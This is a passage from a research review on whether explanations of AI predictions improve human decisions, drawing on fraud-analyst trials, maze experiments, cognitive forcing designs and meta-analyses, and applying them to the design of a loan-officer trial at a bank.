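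The analysts were used to seeing mostly legitimate purchases, so they may also have approved too many when half were fraudulent. That would explain why they did badly in 2021, but not why they did worst with the score alone. The option to escalate probably made little difference to accuracy, since they used it for only 2.2% of purchases with the score alone. Practice with these scores and explanations in the earlier trial may also have helped them.

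Chance could also account for some of it. The 2021 score-only condition had only about 200 purchases, and the three analysts agreed with each other no more than chance would predict on the few they all reviewed. If they happened to do unusually badly in that condition, every explanation would have looked good by comparison. Nobody has varied these design features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

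### What the fraud trials cannot settle

The 2022 trial included only three analysts, although they were the retailer's entire staff for this work. They also used explanations differently, so their average results may not describe anyone else. In interviews after the trial, one said that explanations could point to parts of the data worth checking if they generally fitted the analyst's own experience. Another ignored explanations that made no sense, and the third read explanations carefully and double-checked them.

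Having the three analysts review more purchases would not solve this problem. Suppose an explanation helps half of all analysts and harms the other half equally. Three analysts chosen at random would all belong to the same half one time in four, and the trial would then find a consistent benefit or harm even though the average effect is zero.

The order of the conditions is another weakness. The analysts worked with the data alone, then with the score, and then with each kind of explanation in turn. In the 2022 trial, they saw TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore explanations, which would make TreeSHAP look slow compared with the later ones. But practice can't explain why the analysts were slower with explanations than in the earlier score-only condition, because practice should have made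 them faster.

The ranking of the methods also changed between trials, with LIME the slowest of the three in 2021 and the fastest in 2022. The same methods can rank differently in two trials with the same people, so a designer shouldn't choose one because it did slightly better in a single trial.

The lack of a significant difference in 2022 also does not show that the explanations were harmless, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49.3% of the frauds with the score alone and around 39% with each real method, a drop that could be real or due to chance. Regret was 2.7 points higher with LIME than with the score alone. If that difference is real, it means about 30% more lost revenue.

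Telling similar methods apart would take much larger samples. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 3 points takes 25 times as many cases as detecting one of 15 points. Jesus and colleagues calculated that 300 purchases per method would be enough to detect a 15-point difference. To detect a 3-point difference, they would have needed about 7,500 per method, or 30,000 in total for three methods and a score-only condition. At 50 seconds each, reviewing them would take over 400 hours.

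Testing takes less time if the designer only wants to know whether an explanation has a large effect. The seven conditions in 2022 took at most about 61 hours of reviewing in total. Access is likely to be harder to get than time, because few research teams can use a company's live model, records and staff, but a designer inside the company already has all three. Researchers have also built a simulated version of the fraud task, which would require even fewer resources.

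Even a large trial would cover only one deployment. The fraud trials tested feature attributions on purchases for which the model's predictions were uncertain, so showing similar cases or counterfactuals might have worked better. The analysts also had little time with each method and got no feedback on their decisions, whereas at work they learn which ones were wrong. They said they would trust explanations more if they could see how accurate past ones had been. One wanted all the important information in a single window, which would save time with any explanation method.

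These limits matter less for the retailer than for everyone else, because it tested three methods on its own staff. It found no clear benefit and some delay, so it has little reason to add any of them. A bank can't assume that its loan officers would get the same results.

### More recent trials

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with many more people, conducted with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 participants made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 real submissions should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with recommendations from GPT-4, or with the same kind of recommendations plus a written rationale.

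People followed the recommendations more often when they were given rationales, but they did not make better decisions than with recommendations alone. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that rationales raised compliance by 12 percentage points when GPT-4 rejected a submission on subjective grounds but made no difference when it rejected one on objective grounds. The effects were similar for the 72 experts and the 156 other screeners.

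A later version of the paper is more critical of rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that rationales led people to reject more submissions that an independent expert panel would have advanced. According to the passages Wright quotes, people read the persuasive text instead of checking the submission. In the 2025 conference abstract, people with AI did better than people without it whether or not they saw rationales, but in the later version only recommendations without rationales helped. In both versions, the rationales did not improve quality.

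This experiment had the comparison group and the numbers that many studies lack, but it had no placebo, such as a text that restated the recommendation at length without giving reasons. A placebo would show whether people responded to GPT-4's reasons or to the presence of a fluent paragraph. The result may not apply to feature attributions, since the rationales were plausible arguments and did not describe how GPT-4 had reached its recommendation. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a better one might give better reasons.

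Hospital staff who plan nurses' shifts may also check less when they have an explanation to read. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, a 2026 evaluation, tracked experts' eye movements as they used a prototype. The experts welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but spent less time looking at the shift plan itself. The explanations did not significantly change how much advice the experts accepted or how confident they were.

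Older studies of real work have conflicting results. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) compared explained and unexplained AI advice for domain experts on real job tasks and found that explanations improved performance. In a field experiment at a large fashion company, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, found that employees made worse decisions with a model they could interpret than with one they could not. The comparisons differ because the fashion company's employees got a different model, not just an added explanation. Supporters of testing would expect results to vary between workplaces, but if they vary this much, a designer can't rely on a trial from another workplace and has to run a new one.

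### Designing a sound trial

Above all, a trial at the bank needs a prediction-only condition, to avoid the problem with the anaesthetists' experiment. It should also include a condition in which officers see only the application, because the 2021 fraud trial suggests that a score can make decisions worse. If an explanation only offsets errors that the score causes, the bank may prefer to remove the score.

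The trial also needs a placebo that looks as convincing as the real explanation, such as the shuffled SHAP values suggested earlier. If the placebo helps officers as much as the real explanation does, the bank could look for a cheaper way to slow them down. The bank should use the placebo only in a trial on old applications, where it can't hurt an applicant.

The bank should set the costs of errors before it sees any results, so that nobody can choose costs that favour a particular method. If a default loses $6,000 on average and a repaid loan earns $1,500, one wrong approval costs as much as four wrong refusals. The officers' time also costs money, so an explanation that adds ten seconds to every decision has to save at least as much as that time costs. The bank knows the outcome only for loans that it granted, so a trial on old applications can't show how explanations affect decisions about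 the kind of applicant it has always refused.

The officers should have something at stake as well. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as lenders, helped by an AI that predicted default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Officers whose pay in a trial doesn't depend on their decisions might therefore read explanations they would skip at work.

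Each officer should work under every condition, in an order that varies between officers, so that the bank can separate the effect of an explanation from the effects of practice and fatigue. Before counting results, the bank should also give officers time to learn each method and tell them which decisions were wrong, as would happen in normal use.

The number of officers and applications a test needs depends on the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of adding an explanation. If only a large improvement would justify it, a few dozen officers and several thousand decisions might be enough. A bank with three officers can still find out whether an explanation slows them badly or causes expensive mistakes. It probably can't find out whether SHAP is slightly better than LIME, so it should choose between them on other grounds, such as cost and maintenance.

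## The case that other design choices matter more than the explanation method

The fraud analysts did not make reliably better decisions with any of the three explanation methods than with the model's score alone. A sceptic would tell the retailer to stop comparing methods. On this view, most of the benefit of an AI adviser comes from its prediction, because a prediction that is usually right corrects many of a person's mistakes with or without an explanation. The rest of the benefit depends on the confidence the AI states, what the designer tells users about the AI, and when it gives its advice.

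Without changing the explanation, the bank could display "68 of every 100 applicants like this one default", warn officers that the model does badly on people who have just moved from abroad, or hide the prediction until the officer has entered her own. The sceptic expects these changes to help more than switching between SHAP and similar cases.

### Confidence scores and feature attributions

Two papers from 2020 gave this view much of its early support. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how often people with each characteristic earned that much. They made their own prediction and then chose between it and a model's. Half of them chose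 without seeing the model's prediction.

Some participants also saw the model's confidence, worded as the number of times out of 10 that it would be right about similar people. When confidence was above 80%, they chose the model's answer more often than people who saw no score. Below 60%, they seemed to choose it slightly less often. People without scores chose it at about the same rate whatever the model's confidence, so seeing the scores gave participants' trust some of the resolution that Lee and See describe. The scores had this effect even on participants who couldn't see the prediction.

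But final accuracy did not improve. The model was right on 75% of cases and the people on 65%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. People mostly agreed with the model anyway when it was confident, and the cases it was unsure about were usually hard for people too. An officer who sees "default, 55%" should trust the model less, but overruling it improves accuracy only if she is right more often than the model when they disagree about such applications.

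In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of SHAP values. People switched to the model's answer at about the same rate regardless of the model's confidence, as they did with the prediction alone, and their accuracy did not reliably change. This is weak evidence against SHAP, because only nine people saw the charts and the two comparison groups, taken from the first experiment, had nine people each. The evidence that confidence scores affect trust is stronger because it also comes from the larger experiment.

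A confidence display helps only if its numbers are accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's stated probabilities matched how often it was right, but not every model's do. If the bank's model reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, the display will encourage overreliance. Even accurate scores may not improve decisions. Cohen and colleagues found no reliable gain from showing probabilities for puzzles or LSAT questions.

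### Explanations that make people agree

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in earlier studies where explanations helped, the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's advice would therefore have raised their score. In one experiment on fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%.

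They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers and kept about 100 per condition after screening. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words, chosen by LIME or by a person. For the LSAT questions, it was a short argument adapted from a study guide.

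On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they also saw the AI's prediction and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, more often than the AI alone. With LIME highlighting for the predicted answer added, they were right 88% of the time. No explanation reliably raised accuracy on any of the three tasks, so all the measurable benefit came from the prediction and its confidence score.

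The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. People apparently treated the explanation as a reason to agree. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think the AI's mistakes on those reviews were so obvious that people learned to be wary of it.

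They also tried an adaptive explanation, which highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was below its median and only for the predicted answer otherwise. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes fell in the low-confidence half, so it was wrong on 28% of those reviews and 4% of the rest. People agreed with the AI less in the low-confidence half, but when they doubted it they still had to judge a difficult review themselves, and their final accuracy was no better.

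Human-written highlighting did not reliably improve accuracy either. On the beer reviews, though, 70% of people found the AI's help useful when the adaptive explanations were human-written, compared with 57% when they saw only the confidence score.

No group saw the prediction without a confidence score, so the experiment can't show how much of the seven-point gain on beer reviews came from the score. The researchers coded 409 written answers about how people had used the AI. Ninety answers mentioned the AI's confidence, and 24 of those described a cut-off above which the person was more likely to accept its answer. Only 17 people said they had used the explanation to check the AI's reasoning.

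Predictions affect people's confidence too. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people who saw an AI's predictions were slightly more confident in their decisions than people working alone, and adding explanations did not measurably increase their confidence further. Predictions do not always improve decisions. In the 2021 fraud trial, the analysts were less accurate with the model's score than with only the transaction data.

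### Explanations that let people check the answer

Two of Bansal's co-authors, Fok and Weld, later proposed a reason for these results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation can help a person be more accurate than either she or the AI would be alone only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. The question is whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers yes. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze herself or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws its path, she can trace the line in a few seconds and reject the answer if the line crosses a wall. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of mazes, she is right on 75% alone, and tracing always tells her whether the AI is right. She accepts its correct answers and solves the remaining mazes herself:

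joint accuracy = 0.70 + (0.30 × 0.75) = 92.5%

This assumes that the mazes the AI gets wrong are no harder for her than the others. By the same reasoning, Fok and Weld calculate that even an AI that was right only 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80% alone to 82% with its help.

Checking is usually less complete than this. If the AI's path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another may exist. A path to one exit would not show which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each.

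A forecast of default gives the loan officer much less to check. The officer can confirm that the applicant's debts take 38% of her income, but the applicant may repay anyway. Fok and Weld imagine two borrowers with identical applications and identical predictions. One repays and the other defaults, and no explanation of the prediction could help the officer tell them apart. An explanation might still expose an obvious fault, as when a lung-cancer model highlights something outside the lung. Such cases are rare, because an AI's reasons can be plausible even when its prediction is wrong. An officer who spots a bad reason may also reject a prediction that is correct.

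The same explanation method can let people check the AI's answer on one task but not on another. If the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source answers it. Highlighted praise in a film review does not show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Faithfulness also matters less on this account, at least for a single decision. A path drawn through a maze is equally useful whether or not the AI found its answer by following it.

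Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judge that explanations allowed verification in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three did, and in those three people might have done as well with just predictions and confidence scores. This nearly perfect split may partly reflect hindsight, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. For example, two of the comparisons used written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts, and they judged that only the successful one allowed verification. That one was interactive, which may be why they classified it differently, but judges who hadn't seen the results might have sorted the studies differently.

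Better evidence comes from experiments that varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Fok and Weld count this work among their five successes, but it is also evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Bansal's results, that explanations only make people agree with the AI.

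On easy mazes, people followed wrong advice about as often with explanations as without. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and more so when they were easier to read. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned more money. In the final study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a choice among doing the task alone, checking the AI's answer, and accepting it unchecked. Suppose an easy maze takes 12 seconds to solve and the AI's path takes 10 seconds to trace. Checking saves only two seconds over solving the maze, so a person who wants to avoid effort will accept the answer. If a harder maze takes two minutes to solve but its path still takes 10 seconds to trace, checking becomes attractive. They think many earlier experiments resembled the easy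 maze. For instance, adding up an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient takes about as much effort as guessing the calories in the whole meal.

The maze studies count against the sceptic's claim in its broadest form. A drawn path makes the AI's answer easy to check, and a heatmap of the squares that influenced the AI would not, so the choice of method should matter when people can check the answer. A designer can time how long people take to check an answer with each method and to do the task without help. At the bank, this might favour an explanation that links each figure to the document it came from, because an officer could then find a mistyped income quickly. Those links would not help her with the part of the forecast that depends on the applicant's future.

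### Changing when the advice appears

If people accept advice to save effort, a designer can make accepting it harder. A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick, intuitive decision so that the person has to think. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 online workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One group worked without AI. Two groups saw a simulated AI's suggestions and explanations immediately, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing conditions, participants had to click a button to see the advice, decide before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The explanation was the same in all three.

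The sceptic's best experimental result is that forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and explanation at once. People still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. Because the explanation stayed the same, the change in how people reached the advice must have produced the improvement.

People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A loan officer who decided 60 applications a day would spend half an hour waiting if each prediction took 30 seconds to appear. Asking her to decide before seeing the prediction also loses much of the time the AI could have saved, as Bansal and colleagues point out. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from these designs than people with a low one.

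According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing also made people reject more correct advice, which can cancel the gain. In the earlier loan example, the model was right and the officer's own answer was wrong in 22 cases, and the reverse was true in 12. If a forced wait raised her relative self-reliance by ten percentage points and lowered her relative AI reliance by ten, she would gain 1.2 correct decisions and lose 2.2. Forcing therefore suits decisions where following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

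Schemmer and colleagues' caveat also applies to the experiments by Zhang and He and their colleagues, because people in them also answered before seeing the AI's advice. Explanations might lead to more overreliance in a system that shows its advice immediately.

### Showing evidence without a recommendation

Miller proposed in 2023 that a system should give evidence for and against several hypotheses and leave the choice to the person. Fok and Weld describe this kind of hypothesis-driven support as a way to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. For the loan, the screen might list the applicant's six years in one job as evidence for repayment, and her debts and missed payments as evidence for default. The officer would have no AI recommendation to copy.

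But withholding the recommendation is risky if most of the benefit comes from it. On the beer reviews, doing so would give up some or all of a seven-point gain in the hope of a larger one from balanced evidence. Fok and Weld also expect the approach to take more time and effort. Bansal and colleagues showed some participants evidence for both answers and found no reliable gain in accuracy over showing evidence for the predicted answer alone. But their participants could still see the prediction, so the study did not test Miller's proposal, which withholds it.

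### Comparing six kinds of support

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared explanations with other kinds of support in a single experiment. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions about meal planning for people with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of support. Two were explanations, one in text and one visual. The others were the AI's confidence levels, a box where participants could enter their own confidence, questions from the AI that prompted reflection, and a chart of how well the person and the AI had done so far.

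The AI was right 77.5% of the time. Based on the counts in the paper, people's accuracy rose from 64.6% before they saw its suggestions to 67.5% after. They switched to the correct answer in 200 of the 481 cases (42%) where they were initially wrong and the AI was right, but gave up the correct answer in 94 of the 203 cases (46%) where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. The benefit of seeing a prediction can evidently be small, even when the AI is much more accurate than the person.

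Confidence levels raised accuracy (p = 0.004) and are the only kind of support reported as beneficial in both the abstract and the results. The abstract also lists text explanations and the performance chart as helpful. In the results, however, the chart's effect is not statistically significant (p = 0.092), and visual explanations improve accuracy (p = 0.018) while text explanations apparently do not. The results section mislabels one of the two explanation types, so the effect of each is unclear. According to the abstract, asking people for their own confidence and prompting them with questions may have lowered performance, probably because of the extra effort. Text explanations also made the system seem more complex, raising its average complexity rating from 5.1 to 5.8.

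Only 18 participants received each kind of support, and Chen and colleagues appear to have tested each group against its own earlier answers. If one group improved significantly and another did not, that does not show that the first group's support was better. The experiment is modest evidence for confidence displays, but it can't be used to rank the six designs.

### Telling users about the AI's limits

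The bank could also tell officers more about the model before they start using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, using preregistered hypotheses. Participants rated an AI's judgements of 15 skin lesions. Everyone saw the same display, with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a saliency map.

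The researchers varied the introduction and the set of cases. In the introduction, one group saw no examples, and three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output. Participants then rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

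People who were warned about this weakness had an average trust of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 in the group that saw no examples. But people who saw one example of each kind without the warning averaged 0.71, which was not reliably different from 0.73. The increase may have come from learning more about the system in general, and the warning itself may have added little. Whether the higher trust was better calibrated depended on which measure of the AI's performance the researchers compared it with. Calibration showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases.

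Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained on average 30.6% of the variance in how far people's trust was from the AI's actual performance. The introduction explained a further 3.2%. Part of this gap comes from how they measured calibration. If everyone rated their trust at 70% regardless of what they saw, people whose AI was right on 70% of cases would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was right on 50% would be 20 points off. For the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variance and the introduction a further 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

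The study gives limited support to the view that other design choices matter more than the explanation method. It kept the explanation fixed, so it can't show whether a different one would have had a smaller or larger effect than the introduction. Trust ratings and accuracy estimates were so closely correlated (0.87) that participants may not have distinguished between the two. Participants also didn't have to act on the predictions they rated, so a bank would still need to find out whether officers who know a model's weaknesses overrule more of its mistakes.

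## Does the type of explanation change joint accuracy?

Across pooled experiments, adding an explanation to an AI's prediction makes people slightly more accurate, and no type of explanation is reliably better than the others. But the estimates for each type are too imprecise to rule out differences of a few percentage points, and some experiments have found much larger gains than average.

### A gain of about one decision in a hundred

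A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. Because the experiments use different tasks and scales, analysts first convert each result into a standardised effect:

standardised effect = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of people's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.

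The broadest analysis of explanations is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which covers 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people made decisions that had a right answer, and each person worked under only one condition. Haag excluded forward-simulation studies, in which people guess the model's output.

The last column of this table converts the effects into decisions, assuming a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

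| Comparison | Standardised effect (95% interval) | Extra correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 52 (28 to 76) |
| AI with explanations, against AI without | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 9 (1 to 16) |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 5 (−4 to 14) |
| Feature attributions, against AI without | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) | 11 (2 to 19) |
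| Examples, against AI without | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) | 7 (−14 to 27) |
| Counterfactuals, against AI without | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) | −2 (−26 to 21) |

Most of the benefit over working alone therefore seems to come from the AI's prediction. The explanation adds about nine correct decisions in 1,000.

The conversion is rough because it depends on how many cases each person decides. If people get about 70% right, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points with 20 cases each, but only 6.5 with 50. If scores varied only by chance, an effect of 0.09 would mean about six extra correct decisions per 1,000 with 50 cases each.

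Even nine more correct decisions could be worth having, depending on which errors change. Under the costs assumed earlier, a default loses the bank $6,000 and a repaid loan earns it $1,500. Nine fewer wrong refusals would therefore be worth $13,500, and officers would spend less than three hours reading 1,000 explanations if each took ten seconds. But if there were fifteen fewer wrong refusals and six more wrong approvals, the bank would lose $13,500 even though officers made nine more correct decisions.

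An effect this small is also hard to detect. A single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it. The 68 comparisons with unexplained AI advice average about 113 people each. Results would therefore differ between studies even if explanations had the same effect in all of them.

The true effect may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on how researchers assigned people to groups, whom they excluded and whether they reported results selectively. The effect of explanations was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall effect is 0.07 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The low-risk rating is also fairly lenient, because Haag gave it to studies whose only fault was not fixing an analysis plan in advance.

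### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

The effects of the three explanation types on joint accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). Feature attributions are the only type in the table with an effect reliably above zero, but that is not a good reason to choose them over the others. Their interval is narrower than the other two, and much of each of the other intervals lies above the attribution estimate.

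The results also don't show that the types are equally good. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that, per 1,000 decisions, attributions could lead to between 12 fewer and 38 more correct decisions than counterfactuals, and between 18 fewer and 26 more than examples. Differences at the ends of these ranges could matter to a bank.

Most of this evidence also compares types across different tasks, which can hide a difference or even reverse it. Suppose that on fake hotel reviews, attributions raise accuracy by two percentage points and counterfactuals by three, and that on loan applications, attributions lower it by one point and counterfactuals have no effect. Counterfactuals are better on both tasks, but if researchers test attributions mainly on reviews and counterfactuals mainly on loans, the pooled results will show a gain of nearly two points for attributions and almost none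 for counterfactuals.

Haag's categories are also broad. The counterfactual group includes anchor rules, which are close to the opposite of counterfactuals because they give conditions that are enough to keep the prediction as it is. For the applicant with the $15,000 loan, an anchor might read, "If debts take more than 35% of income and the applicant has missed two payments, the model predicts default 95% of the time." The estimate of −0.02 therefore doesn't measure the effect of counterfactuals alone. The attribution group includes heatmaps, explanations of single predictions and rankings of the features that matter most to the model overall.

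The analysis does not group written rationales separately, although designers increasingly use them. It also excludes numerical estimates, such as the price of a house. Because it measures only accuracy, an explanation that halved the time per decision without changing accuracy would appear useless. In the comparison groups, some people saw only a prediction and others also saw the AI's confidence, which gives the explanation less to add.

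Haag suggests that the averages may be similar because, according to cognitive fit theory, one type of explanation might help on some tasks and do harm on others, leaving its average effect near zero. This would favor matching explanations to tasks. If such offsetting effects were common, results should vary between studies more than chance would explain.

The effects vary between comparisons, but a few results account for most of the variation. Haag estimates that 50% of the variation between the 68 comparisons reflects real differences rather than sampling error. Without five unusual results, the figure falls to 15%, which chance could explain, and the average effect barely changes, at 0.10. The other 63 comparisons look roughly consistent with a single small effect. This is evidence against the idea that fit makes a large difference on most tasks, but it doesn't rule out moderate differences,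 because removing the most extreme results always reduces the variation and small experiments give noisy estimates. The five exceptions might also be the cases where fit mattered most.

### Earlier and later meta-analyses

The first meta-analysis of this question reached a similar estimate from much less data. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found nine suitable articles. AI with explanations beat no AI by 0.59, and it beat AI without explanations by 0.07 (interval −0.15 to 0.30). Haag's analysis includes some of the same experiments, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

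The 2022 analysis also estimated that the true effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 points, explanations could lower accuracy by about six points in the next setting or raise it by about seven. The average is therefore of little use for predicting the effect at one particular bank.

The extremes in that analysis also show that the type of explanation predicts little. The largest gain over unexplained advice came from an experiment on type 1 diabetes that tested rules and examples, and the largest loss came from one that tested rules. However, Schemmer and colleagues defined explanations broadly, including confidence scores and arguments and highlighting by human experts, whereas Haag counted only explanations from XAI methods.

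Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, asked more broadly whether people and AI achieve complementary performance. They analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of complementary performance, scoring 0.23 standard deviations below whichever was better, the people or the AI.

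Neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either figure. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's because it compares experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and the two groups may have differed in many other ways. It also groups all types of explanation together.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for several tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by following the AI every time. On photographs of birds,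 people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They advise researchers to focus less on explanations and more on the relative skill of people and AI, the type of task and the division of work.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* disputes that advice after reanalysing the same 74 papers. Most of the experiments never told people whether their decisions had been right. In the ones that did, explanations were associated with complementary performance, and in the rest with a shortfall. Feedback could plausibly have this effect, because an officer who learns the outcomes might notice that the model is usually wrong when job history tops its list of reasons, which she could not learn from explanations alone. But the evidence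 is tentative, since studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Later research on large language models has found somewhat different results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results, and people checked samples of the work. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by an effect size of 0.35.

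People improved more over their unaided performance in experiments where the AI's output came with an explanation (p = 0.002). The paper reports no similar link between explanations and complementary performance.

That is a hopeful sign for written rationales, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the improvement. People also gained more when the AI was better than they were, so the link could exist only because the systems that gave explanations were stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory for that reason. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and the comparison is with people working alone, not with people given unexplained advice.

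### Comparing types on the same task

Experiments that test several explanation types on one task avoid mixing tasks, but most are too small to distinguish the types' effects. Haag estimates a gap of 0.13 between attributions and counterfactuals. An experiment would need roughly 900 people per type to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

The loan study in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* had 288 people in six groups. One group worked without AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. The other four also saw one type of explanation each: three similar past applications, a chart of SHAP values, an anchor rule or three counterfactuals. Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more for a small bonus per correct answer. The AI was right on five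 of the second eight.

Cau and Spano expected SHAP to produce the highest accuracy, but it did not. In the planned analysis, SHAP (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) had similar estimated gains over the group that had no AI. Both missed the study's threshold of 0.01, which was strict because the researchers were testing several hypotheses. These results don't support a contrast as clear as the one in the abstract, which reports that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy while feature attributions did not. A designer who read only the abstract would probably choose counterfactuals.

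If people without AI had been right on 45% of applications, the estimates would imply about 53% accuracy with SHAP and 55% with counterfactuals. The two-point gap is well within the margin of error of around eight points in either direction. These figures don't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the comparison group also had no AI predictions.

The claim about counterfactuals comes from a later, exploratory analysis that separated applications the AI got right from those it got wrong. Counterfactuals were associated with higher accuracy (p = 0.0015), but a second term almost cancelled the gain when the AI was right. If these terms have their usual meaning, counterfactuals helped mainly on the three applications that the AI got wrong. This would be valuable if another experiment confirmed it, because these are the cases where a person can improve on the AI's decision. But researchers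 who test many combinations after the fact will sometimes find one that stands out by chance.

Accuracy varied far more between applications than between explanations. People who had the AI's help decided correctly 88% of the time when the AI was right with high confidence, 57% when it was right with low confidence, and 23% when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 52%, below the AI's 62.5%, so feedback on eight practice applications was evidently not enough for complementary performance on this task.

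Other direct comparisons gave mixed results. Haag describes a 2023 study by Herm on classifying medical images, in which explanations of why the model made a prediction were associated with higher performance and less mental effort than counterfactuals. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of similar images and Grad-CAM heatmaps reversed between everyday photographs and dog breeds. Cohen and colleagues found that written rationales helped on law-school questions but not reliably on puzzles.

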